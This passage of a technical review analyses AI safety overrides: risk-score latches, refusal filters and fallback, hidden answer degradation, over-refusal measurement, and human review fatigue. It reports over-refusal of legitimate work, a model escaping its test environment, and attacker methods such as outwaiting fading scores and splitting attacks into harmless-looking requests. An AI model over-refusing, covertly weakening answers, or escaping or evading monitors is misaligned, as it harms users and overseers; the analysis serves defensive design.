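Here rᵢ is the strongest evidence of an attack in task i, and Ξᵢ₋₁ is the score after the previous task. The factor γᵢ controls how much of the old score remains. It is normally below 1, so the score fades when nothing suspicious happens. Once the system detects a violation of certain structural rules, γᵢ stays at 1 and the score can no longer fall. These violations include forging the source of a task, tampering with stored memory and resubmitting rejected work without a new authorisation.

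A high score alone never sets this latch. LoopHarness also excludes from the score how much damage an action could do and how unsure a reviewing model is about it. An authorised deletion may be drastic without being suspicious, and a latch that responded to every such action would soon lock a harmless agent. This narrow trigger reduces false alarms, but suspicious behaviour that breaks no structural rule raises the score only temporarily. Wu and colleagues identify avoiding those rules as the attacker's main way to defeat the latch.

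To see why fading is a weakness, suppose a task raises the score to ρ and nothing suspicious follows. After k quiet tasks, the score is γᵏρ. If LoopHarness withholds a risky task while the score is at or above a threshold θ, it allows the task again after

k* = ⌊log(ρ/θ) / log(1/γ)⌋ + 1

quiet tasks, where the brackets mean rounding down. This number doesn't depend on how long the agent will run. With ρ = 0.8, γ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the score falls to 0.56 after one quiet task and to 0.392 after two, so the gate reopens at the second. Slower fading only lengthens the wait. With γ = 0.99 it would be 47 tasks, which is little protection if the agent runs for thousands.

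Wu and colleagues tested these settings on 200 benchmark tasks, placing each one late in a series of ten. An early warning raised the score to 0.8. One, two or four quiet tasks followed, and then a task that the system should have withheld because of the warning. An attack counted as successful if that task went ahead. The table shows the results for a score with no memory, a fading score and a latched score.

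| Quiet tasks | Fading score before the withheld task | Attack success, no memory | Attack success, fading | Attack success, latched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.560 | 97.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.392 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.193 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0.0% |

The fading score gave full protection for one task and none afterwards, as the formula predicts. The latched score stayed at 0.8 throughout. In matching runs without the warning, the agent completed 95.5 to 97.5 percent of the same tasks under all three rules, so the latch did not noticeably reduce task completion when nothing triggered it.

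The experiment confirms that the software follows the formula but can't show how often a warning should lead to a lasting restriction. The withheld task was an ordinary benchmark task, and running it counted as an attack only because of the earlier warning. In a separate run, Wu and colleagues removed the component that turns the score into restrictions, and attack success returned to 97.0 percent, which shows that remembering the warning is not enough.

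### What happened when the latch was set

Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker whose only aim was to set the latch. The share of runs in which LoopHarness blocked none of the agent's tasks was 100 percent in ordinary harmless runs of ten tasks and 0.0 percent with the latch set.

The 0.0 percent means that every run had at least one blocked task, not that the agent completed nothing. A run with nine finished tasks and one blocked task counts the same as a run with every task blocked. LoopHarness can restrict an agent by degrees, because each task can have its own risk limit and the agent's privileges shrink in steps as the score rises, but the figure doesn't measure how much work each run lost. The comparison systems scored between 90.7 and 100 percent in the same test. One of them kept a fading score but had no component to act on it, so its 100 percent doesn't show that fading would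 have avoided the loss.

LoopHarness also recorded no forced halts or escalations to an operator in these runs. The score was evidently high enough to block work but too low to trigger either. In practice this could be worse than a halt, because people soon notice a stopped agent, but one that keeps running with some of its work blocked could stay that way until somebody misses the results. A false alarm that set the same latch would have the same effect without any attacker.

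### Timers and sustained low scores

A latch keeps a harmless system locked for more of the time when releases are slow. If a release takes L steps and the system's false-alarm rate is a, the system is locked for a fraction L / (L + 1/a) of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, this is about 1 percent of the time if a release takes ten steps, and 9 percent if it takes 100.

A timer is the easiest way to keep L small. It needs no reviewer and puts a fixed limit on the damage from each false alarm. But it releases the system without checking whether the danger has passed, and an attacker who knows its length can wait. A fading score works like a timer that runs longer when the evidence is stronger, but evidence only slightly above the threshold keeps the restriction in force for almost no time. In the LoopHarness example, any warning below about 0.71 would have worn off after a single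 quiet task.

Hysteresis makes release harder than restriction by using two thresholds. The system restricts when a score rises above the upper threshold and releases only after the score has stayed below the lower threshold for some time. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) applies this rule to a robot arm that a small control model normally operates. When a probe reading the small model's internal activity predicts failure, a larger model takes over for at least 30 control steps. The small model regains control only after the score has stayed below the lower threshold for the whole holding period. This prevents a borderline score from switching the robot rapidly between the two models.

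AEGIS switches to a more capable model rather than a more cautious one, so only its release rule applies to caution-only overrides. Chen's experiment doesn't test that rule, because it varies which steps trigger the switch and not how the robot switches back. It does illustrate that the score used to lift a restriction has to come from something the restriction leaves running. The smaller model keeps running while the larger one controls the arm, so that the probe has something to read. If a restriction also stopped the behaviour that produces the score, the score would fall simply because the restriction was working.

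Hysteresis makes an attacker wait longer, but the attacker can still outlast the restriction. If the LoopHarness example required a fading score to stay below 0.2 for three tasks in a row, the gate would reopen at the sixth quiet task instead of the second.

### Requiring fresh evidence

A stricter rule requires positive evidence that risk is low, so that a lack of alarms is not enough. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, apply it to image classifiers whose accuracy may decline as the images they receive change. Their system, Drift2Act, draws a random sample of recent cases, obtains the correct answers and calculates the classifier's error rate on them. It then adds a margin for the uncertainty of a small sample:

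upper bound on current risk = error rate in the sample + margin.

The classifier operates normally only if this bound is at or below a chosen limit. Otherwise, the system withholds the classifier's answers or passes cases to a fallback such as human review. Drift2Act also has timers, which limit how often it retrains the classifier or restores an earlier version but don't lift the restriction.

Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler standard bound, shows how the margin shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the limit is 20 percent, the sample has a 5 percent error rate, and the designer wants 95 percent confidence from a single check. With 50 labelled cases, the margin is about 17 percentage points and the bound is 22 percent, so the restriction stays. With 200 cases, the margin is about 9 points and the bound is 14 percent, so the system can resume. Drift2Act needs a bound that stays valid over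 repeated checks, which generally requires a wider margin. In either case, waiting without collecting evidence doesn't lift the restriction.

Lamaakal and colleagues compared their controller with a version that lacked this bound. On tissue images from a series of hospitals, safety violations fell from seven to none with the bound, while operating costs rose by about a third. On a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, violations fell from eleven to one, with a similar rise in operating costs. The hospital sequence returned to an earlier hospital to test whether a controller would overreact irreversibly. A permanent latch does badly in this case because the restriction remains after the original conditions return.

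These tests used changing data but did not include an attacker who adapts to the release rule. Such an attacker could behave well while the system collects its sample, then resume the attack after release. An average error rate can also hide a single disastrous action. The method is better suited to problems that show up in ordinary cases, such as declining accuracy, than to a hijacked agent that is waiting for an opportunity.

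### Switching back in the Simplex architecture

Control engineers have faced the same choice with machines. The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe with a simple, trusted one, and a monitor switches control between them. Engineers originally proposed the architecture for testing new controllers and upgrading control software while it runs, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

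Accounts differ on whether control should ever return to the high-performance controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in traditional Simplex, the trusted controller stays in control forever once it takes over. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead describes a monitor that can switch back when the system is safe and stable.

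Phan and colleagues favour switching control back from the trusted controller. That controller may do little more than brake, in which case a rover that stays under its control will never reach its destination. Switching back also allows the trusted controller to be simpler, because it only has to keep the machine safe, not complete the mission.

Their argument that this is safe depends on when the monitor intervenes. A rover moving at speed v with a maximum braking rate of a_max needs a distance of v² / (2a_max) to stop. As long as this is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle, the trusted controller can still prevent a collision. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the high-performance controller's next action would take the rover out of this recoverable region. If it would, the trusted controller takes over.

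Phan and colleagues propose two rules for returning control to the high-performance controller. The monitor can simulate that controller for some number of steps and return control if none of them would trigger another takeover. Or it can return control once the rover is far enough from the boundary where takeovers happen. To prevent rapid switching, both rules require more than the absence of the original trigger. Phan and colleagues argue that the choice between them doesn't affect safety. If control returns too early, the monitor takes it away again before the rover leaves the recoverable region, so the only consequence is an extra switch.

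This reasoning is sound under its assumptions, but AI agents make them hard to meet. The monitor has to observe the machine's full state, predict the next step and identify exactly which states the trusted controller can still recover from. If the rover is in a safe position now, control can be returned to it whatever happened a minute ago. With an AI agent, an alarm may be evidence of something the monitor can't observe, such as an instruction planted in the agent's memory, which can remain after the suspicious behaviour stops. The monitor may also miss the next harmful action, so returning control too early could do much more harm than an extra switch.

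Phan and colleagues also require something to change before control returns, and this condition does carry over to AI agents. While the trusted controller operates the machine, their system retrains the neural controller in simulation and penalises the actions that would have caused a takeover. Without such a correction, the controller may repeat its mistake.

An override that silently corrects mistakes during training can leave the underlying fault in place. In tests with a simulated pendulum that a controller has to keep upright, some controllers were trained by replacing each unrecoverable action with the trusted controller's safe one. Those controllers proposed unrecoverable actions in every one of 1,000 test runs, while controllers trained with a penalty for such actions proposed none.

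### Clearance by a person

If the cause of an alarm may be hidden, someone may have to investigate before the restriction ends. Wu and colleagues recommend an explicit, authenticated release with limited scope. They have not built one for the LoopHarness risk score, so a person cannot yet clear that score in the system they tested.

LoopHarness does have a release of this kind for individual pieces of rejected work. The agent may resume such work only with a signed authorisation issued after the rejection. A single record must cover both the type of action and its destination, so that an attacker can't combine permission for a payment from one record with a recipient from another. Of 200 attacks that resubmitted rejected work with an authorisation issued before the rejection, none succeeded with this check, while 97.5 percent succeeded without it.

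Limiting the scope also answers part of Marín and Chaudhary's objection to emergency override flags, because a thief can do much less with a stolen approval that covers only one action and one destination. Their own design moves the release channel out of the agent's reach but still relies on an operator for release, so that operator's account needs protecting too.

A narrow release should also leave the evidence in place. Approving one payment, for example, should allow that payment but keep the risk score, so that the next risky task still needs its own approval. Resetting the score to zero would reopen every other task that the warning had blocked.

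Designers also have to prevent unintended releases. If a latch exists only in working memory, restarting the program clears it. LoopHarness saves its score and counters in a cryptographically protected record, and restoring an earlier version of the agent's memory doesn't restore earlier counters. In a test where an attacker altered stored records after a simulated crash, the attack succeeded in 96.0 percent of runs without this protection and in none with it.

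None of this helps if no one is available to give clearance. Wu and colleagues warn that if a system halts and escalates to a channel no one is staffing, the safety mechanism makes the system unavailable. The harmless system with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would spend half its time locked if it waited an average of 1,000 steps for each release.

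## Refusal filters and fallback to a weaker model

Chat assistants receive too many requests for people to approve each restriction, so developers leave most of these decisions to a refusal filter. The filter is usually a classifier smaller than the model it guards. It can refuse a request, fall back to a weaker model, or stop a reply partway through. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filters on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 check everything those models read, including memory, search results and files. A user can therefore lose a reply because of text somebody else wrote.

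Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Fable 5.1's two-stage filter for cyberattacks. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the main model's internal activity, and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reads the escalated conversations, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks them.

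Like any caution-only override, such a filter cannot make the main model answer a request the model declines. If the filter does not flag the request, the user still receives the model's refusal.

Fallback to a weaker model reduces what a system can do, but it can also make the system more willing to comply. If a filter diverts a request before the main model has replied, the weaker model may agree to something the main model would have declined. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its filters and fallback switched on in about 720 simulated investigations. Several scores for misbehaviour became slightly worse because the replacement models followed Anthropic's intended behaviour less reliably. Anthropic's defence is that a weaker model is also less able to give dangerous help.

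### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched one model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5, which had some of the filters lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Fable 5 would pass flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It would also pass on suspected distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

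In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request went to Opus 4.8 and the user saw a notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that a flagged request through the API, the interface that programmers use, failed with a stated reason unless the developer had switched fallback on. In the apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model after a fallback. This is a mild latch, because the user can switch back at any time. But the original request is still in the conversation and may set off the filter again unless the user edits it.

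Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company deliberately blocked almost everything in biology at launch. Good and bad uses of biology often look alike: making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. Capable attackers know this and present dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic did not yet have a classifier precise enough to separate the two, and waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. The company also judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and by the cost rule, a miss that harmful justifies intervening on requests that are probably harmless.

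Across all subjects, fallback occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but the rate could be much higher for some groups of users. If biologists account for 1 percent of sessions and the filter diverts all of those sessions, they add only one percentage point to the overall rate. Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions.

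Users complained soon after the launch. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered the fallback "sometimes comically" broad. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a researcher who builds language models described the biology and cybersecurity filters as quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but accepted Anthropic's right to use them. The researcher objected instead to a safeguard that users could not see.

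### The hidden safeguard

This safeguard applied to requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. According to the original system card, which Interconnects quotes, Fable 5 would "limit effectiveness" on these requests rather than hand them to another model, and it would not tell the user. The user would get a worse answer under Fable 5's name. The methods included changing the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and retraining a small set of its weights.

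The Interconnects researcher wrote that this misled users and made the model impossible to trust for professional work, and asked why Anthropic had not used an ordinary classifier. Two days after the launch, Anthropic switched to one, so flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did in biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's apology and explanation. Anthropic said that visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust, which takes time. Invisible ones can have a narrower target, which had let the company launch quickly with "very few false positives".

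The explanation implies that a visible safeguard would cause more false alarms, although Anthropic did not forecast an increase. An attacker who sees every block can reword a request until it passes, so the designer has to block more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Anthropic also makes probing more expensive in order to disrupt coordinated attacks. As of September 2026, it charges for requests about biology, distillation or frontier model development even when it blocks them before any reply. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, because false alarms are more common in cybersecurity.

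Hiding a safeguard makes each false positive worse for the person affected. Users who see a notice can rephrase the question, complain or use another model, but users who aren't told may rely on the weakened answer. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the claim of very few false positives either, because the affected users would not have known. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

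### Narrowing the filters

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules about what to flag that is separate from Claude's own constitution. The new rules describe harmless uses in detail. Anthropic then asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, so Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

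Anthropic published no figure for how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. It says only that it verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that can serve good or bad ends. The 85 percent reduction in fallbacks is not enough to show that the classifier became more accurate, because raising the old classifier's alarm threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, while letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic did retrain the classifier and reports that it now draws finer distinctions, so at least part of the reduction probably came without extra misses. The figure also covers all biology fallbacks, including justified ones, so it is not a change in the false-alarm rate.

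Each remaining fallback also reduces answer quality less than it did in June. Flagged biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, which is better than Opus 4.8 in every area, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

Fable 5.1 followed in September with the same biology safeguards and narrower ones for cybersecurity. Anyone may now use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic still blocks searches for them in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. The company expects significantly fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5 has.

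For cybersecurity, Anthropic does publish evidence about misses. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top score on a set of harmful examples, which is reassuring but means the set is too easy to reveal the remaining misses. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan tried to extract information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and obtained something useful on two of the dual-use ones.

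### What fallback costs in capability

Independent testers had trouble measuring Fable 5 because they could not always tell which model had answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, collects their results from the weeks after launch. The testers differed in how they scored the tasks that the filters flagged.

| Test | Treatment of flagged tasks | Fable 5's score |
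|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Opus 4.8 answered them | 64.9 (first place) |
| Vals Index | Opus 4.8 answered them | 75.14% |
| Vals Index | Counted as failures | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | Opus 4.8 answered them | 93.18% (2nd place) |
| GPQA Diamond | Counted as failures | 55.56% (94th place) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Left out | 22.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Included | 22.0% |

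GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. The gap of 37.6 percentage points between its two scores is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the filters must have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. The higher score measures the two models working together, and the lower one measures what a programmer receives without fallback, so neither measures Fable 5's own ability in science.

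The pair did well because Opus 4.8 can already answer most of these questions, as is often the case with exam questions. Fallback mainly lowers performance on tasks that only the stronger model can do.

Agents' Last Exam, which sets long practical tasks, comes closer to measuring that loss. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks that the filters diverted, but these were different tasks, often in science, and nobody knows how Fable 5 would have done on them alone. The testers also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of tasks, which would make the combined score about 21.0 percent rather than the published 22.0, so the published numbers probably rest on different counts.

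Anthropic's September system card allows a cleaner comparison, in which the model stays the same and only the safeguards change. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, many of them close to scientific research, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. Fable 5.1, which has the same weights but stricter safeguards, scored 55.8 percent. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap is about twice its own standard error and is probably real, though imprecise. Opus 5 scored 52.3 percent. On these figures, the stricter safeguards removed more than half of the new model's lead over Opus 5. The test's subjects are more likely than everyday work to trigger the filters.

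In cybersecurity, the filters are meant to remove Fable 5.1's entire advantage over Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that they fired consistently across its tests of hacking ability, so the two models performed almost identically.

The apparent rate of fallback also depends on whether it is counted per session or per turn. In one test where agents had to rebuild entire programs, the fallback model completed at least one turn in 72 percent of the runs, but it handled under 1 percent of all turns. The rate per session will therefore rise as people give agents longer jobs, even if the filter does not change.

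### How developers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal tests measure how often a model declines harmless questions that sound harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 such questions, for example about how to "kill" a running computer program, and 200 harmful ones, so that a model cannot do well by answering everything. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2024) used language models to produce 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, and found that models that rejected more harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too.

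Recent Claude models refuse very few harmless prompts on Anthropic's version of such a test, which covers 16 subject areas in seven languages. Through the API, Fable 5.1 refused none, Fable 5 refused 0.01 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59 percent. On the Claude website, where Anthropic adds written safety instructions to every conversation, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34 percent, Fable 5 refused 0.59 percent and Sonnet 5 refused 1.54 percent.

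Anthropic runs a matching test with harmful prompts, so readers can see how the website's instructions affect both kinds of error. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.33 percent of harmful prompts through the API and 0.47 percent on the website. The instructions prevented nearly five harmful answers per 100 harmful prompts and added about one needless refusal per 300 harmless prompts. Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare harmful requests are.

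Anthropic switched off its production classifiers for this test, so these over-refusal rates measure only how often the model itself refuses. Fable 5 had a rate of 0.01 percent because most of its caution came from its filter, which diverted almost every biology question at launch.

Anthropic measures its classifiers separately, on real traffic. The Fable filters follow the design of its constitutional classifiers, which learn from artificial examples generated from written rules. The first version, published in 2025, raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes the next generation, which refused 0.05 percent of production traffic. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, this is close to the false-alarm rate. It can't be applied to Fable 5, because those classifiers guarded against a narrow range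 of weapons-related requests, while the Fable filters cover large parts of whole fields.

To test the cybersecurity filter on defensive work, Anthropic sampled cyber-related conversations from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Real conversations reflect users' experience better than invented prompts, but this sample would have missed people who had already given up on Claude for security work.

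These figures depend on what counts as a false alarm. Anthropic defines one as a block on a use that the classifier is not intended to block. The classifier is intended to block a vaccine researcher's question about virology, so diverting it counts as a success even if the research is harmless. The same applies to a defender who looks for flaws in a compiled program. If any intervention on a harmless use counts as a false alarm, Anthropic's figures understate the rate, especially for the professionals with the most to gain from the model.

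### Costs that a refusal log leaves out

The filter's log of blocked requests does not record whether the user found the answer elsewhere, lost an afternoon or dropped the project, and it omits the questions that people stopped asking.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls this problem the "safety penalty" and argues that it falls on defenders. Security analysts have to take malware apart and understand working attacks, and a filter can easily misclassify this as preparing an attack. After each refusal, the analyst has to do the work by hand, which is especially damaging during an attack. Attackers can avoid the penalty by running a less restricted model on their own computers.

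Talos's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, delayed the company's response, though Talos does not say by how long. Talos points out that Hugging Face could switch quickly only because hosting such models is its business, and that most organisations could not.

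The case shows that a refusal can slow a defender and push the work to a less restricted model, but it is a single case, and Talos doesn't report how often this happens. Talos also reports, without numbers, that state-sponsored attackers moved to models on their own machines after AI companies banned them. Anthropic's fallback figures don't show how many users leave, because they count only diverted requests. The company calls fallback a far better experience than outright refusal, which is plausible and should persuade some users to stay, but its launch announcement has no data on whether they do. Talos advises security teams to track how often their models refuse them. If teams also recorded where the refused work went next, these counts would give a first estimate of how much work refusals push to other models.

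Talos and Anthropic also disagree about how far ahead the filtered models are. Talos writes that freely available models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, the filters keep little from attackers, and defenders who can switch models lose little beyond the time it takes to switch. Anthropic assesses that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities in biology that are available nowhere else. If so, the filter prevents more harm, but a legitimate researcher who is turned away also loses more. The two assessments concern different fields, so they could both be right, in which case a broad filter would be easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity.

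One of Talos's proposed solutions is a gateway on the customer's side that detects each refusal and automatically sends the request to a smaller, unrestricted model that the customer controls. The provider's filter can still only make the provider's own model more cautious, but for the customer the fallback works in reverse, because a refusal now leads to a more permissive answer. The filter no longer has complete mediation, since a refused request can reach another model without passing through it.

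### Verified access

Anthropic has responded to these complaints by lifting some filters for people whose identity and work it has checked. This is a release because the developer, not the filter, grants it. Organisations can apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program for biology and a Cyber Verification Program for security work. The release can be limited by subject. In June, for instance, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters still on.

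Such a release is much broader than permission for one payment to one recipient, because it covers every later request in its subject. A dishonest employee or someone who steals an account therefore gains a lot. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. That may help it catch misuse, but only after the model has answered.

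Verification is also slow to reach new models. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic directed security professionals whose work the model blocked to Opus 5, and promised them Mythos 5.1 "in the near future". Opus 5.5 was not part of the cyber programme when it later launched. A company that has not enrolled before an attack is unlikely to get through the checks during one. Talos wants to go further and let the organisation using the model control the safeguards, which would remove the delay but also the outside check.

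Anthropic also offers the stronger model by restricting the task instead of the person. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. They benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws without having direct access to it.

### Partial answers in place of refusals

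OpenAI has tried to reduce the number of all-or-nothing decisions. Its paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method it used to train GPT-5. Earlier training taught models to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. Safe-completion training judges the answer. A grader scores each answer for safety and for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

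reward = safety × helpfulness.

Suppose a user asks how much current it takes to ignite a firework. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains general safety rules and refers the user to the manufacturer's manual might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model learns to give as much help as it safely can, whether or not the user is honest.

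OpenAI reports that models trained this way were more helpful than models trained to refuse, and also safer, especially on dual-use questions, and that their mistakes were less severe. The method suits questions where a general answer is useful and only the details are dangerous. It is less useful to a virologist who needs those details. Because the restraint is trained into the model, it cannot replace a caution-only override, but a developer can use both by putting a filter around a model that gives partial answers.

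Neither measure deals well with an attacker who combines answers to requests that each look harmless. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known cyberattacks. The filters blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, the testers split the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as writing a fix and a test for it, and Fable 5.1 helped because Anthropic's policy allows such requests. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, with a weaker model supplying the critical last steps, and the other six did not. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved about as much without Fable 5.1's help. If that is right, allowing the requests gave the testers little extra help, but they still used permitted answers to build working attacks.

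## Escalation to human reviewers and alarm fatigue

Unlike a refusal filter, which settles a case by itself, escalation relies on a person. It adds safety only if that person reviews the case in time and judges it better than the system would have. Even an inattentive reviewer prevents some harm if the system would otherwise have allowed the action. But if the system would have refused, a reviewer can only let more harmful actions through, and the benefit is fewer needless refusals.

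The effect of a late review depends on the system's design. A late review delays the payment if the system holds it until somebody answers, but if the system releases the payment after a timeout, a review that comes later can't stop it.

### How long review takes

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, its checks escalate 1 percent of them, and each review takes two minutes. The 1,000 daily reviews would take about 33 hours, which is more than four people can do in eight-hour shifts. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier base-rate example, at most ten of the escalated actions are harmful, so a reviewer who approves everything is right at least 99 percent of the time.

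Hiring people for exactly 33 hours of work would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and the length of a review varies randomly around its average. If the reviewer is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait before a review starts, measured in review times, is

ρ / (1 − ρ).

If a review takes two minutes on average, requests to a reviewer who is busy 80 percent of the time wait an average of eight minutes, or 4 review times. At 95 percent, they wait 38 minutes, or 19 review times. An increase of only 19 percent in requests raises the load from 80 to 95 percent, so a slightly more sensitive check can make the wait almost five times as long. When five reviewers share a queue, the average waits at these two loads are much shorter, about 0.55 and 3.5 review times, but the wait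 grows by an even larger factor.

During a surge, requests arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, and the backlog grows. If requests come in at twice the reviewers' capacity for an hour, an hour's work is left over. Reviewers who are normally busy 80 percent of the time have a fifth of their time to spare, so they need five hours to clear it.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or edits files. Users approved 93 percent of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both articles promote auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run for longer.

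A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, since most of the commands are safe. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Plans come up less often than command prompts, and users may reject them for reasons unrelated to danger, such as having a better idea. So people do push back on some kinds of request, but they might not reject many more commands if they read each one.

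A controlled test gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command was run. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

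| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the commands, and the classifier stopped 89 percent. Under the strictest-wins rule, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses. The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, so adding human review would have helped even less than the 13.6 percent suggests.

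Testers also stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Alarm fatigue, the decline in people's attention and response as they face many alarms that are mostly false, would produce this pattern. Part of the drop could have another cause, because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point.

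The test probably exaggerates how badly people do in their own work. The testers had no code to lose, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The test also measured only misses. For false alarms, Anthropic's earlier article reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from employees' real work. The difference between 13.6 and 89 percent is so large that it would remain even after a large correction.

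The cost rule shows what such a low figure means. Keep the earlier costs of $5,000 for a missed harm, $5 for a needless refusal and $1 for a review, but suppose that the reviewer, while approving every harmless action, stops only a share s of the harmful ones. If p is the probability of harm, asking is cheaper than allowing only when

s × p × 5,000 > 1,

and cheaper than refusing only when

1 + (1 − s) × p × 5,000 < 5 × (1 − p).

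No value of p satisfies both conditions unless s is above about 20 percent, the cost of a review divided by the cost of a needless refusal. A reviewer who stops 13.6 percent of harmful actions is below that minimum, so the system should never ask for a review and should allow or refuse each action using the earlier threshold of about 0.1 percent.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded each session and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker than the test because users choose the mode themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer who switches to manual checks whenever the agent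 works on live infrastructure. If others do the same, serious accidents would be more common in manual sessions even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

Some users bypass the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An escalation rule that interrupts people too often can therefore end up giving no protection, because people bypass it.

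### Control returns to the user after repeated blocks

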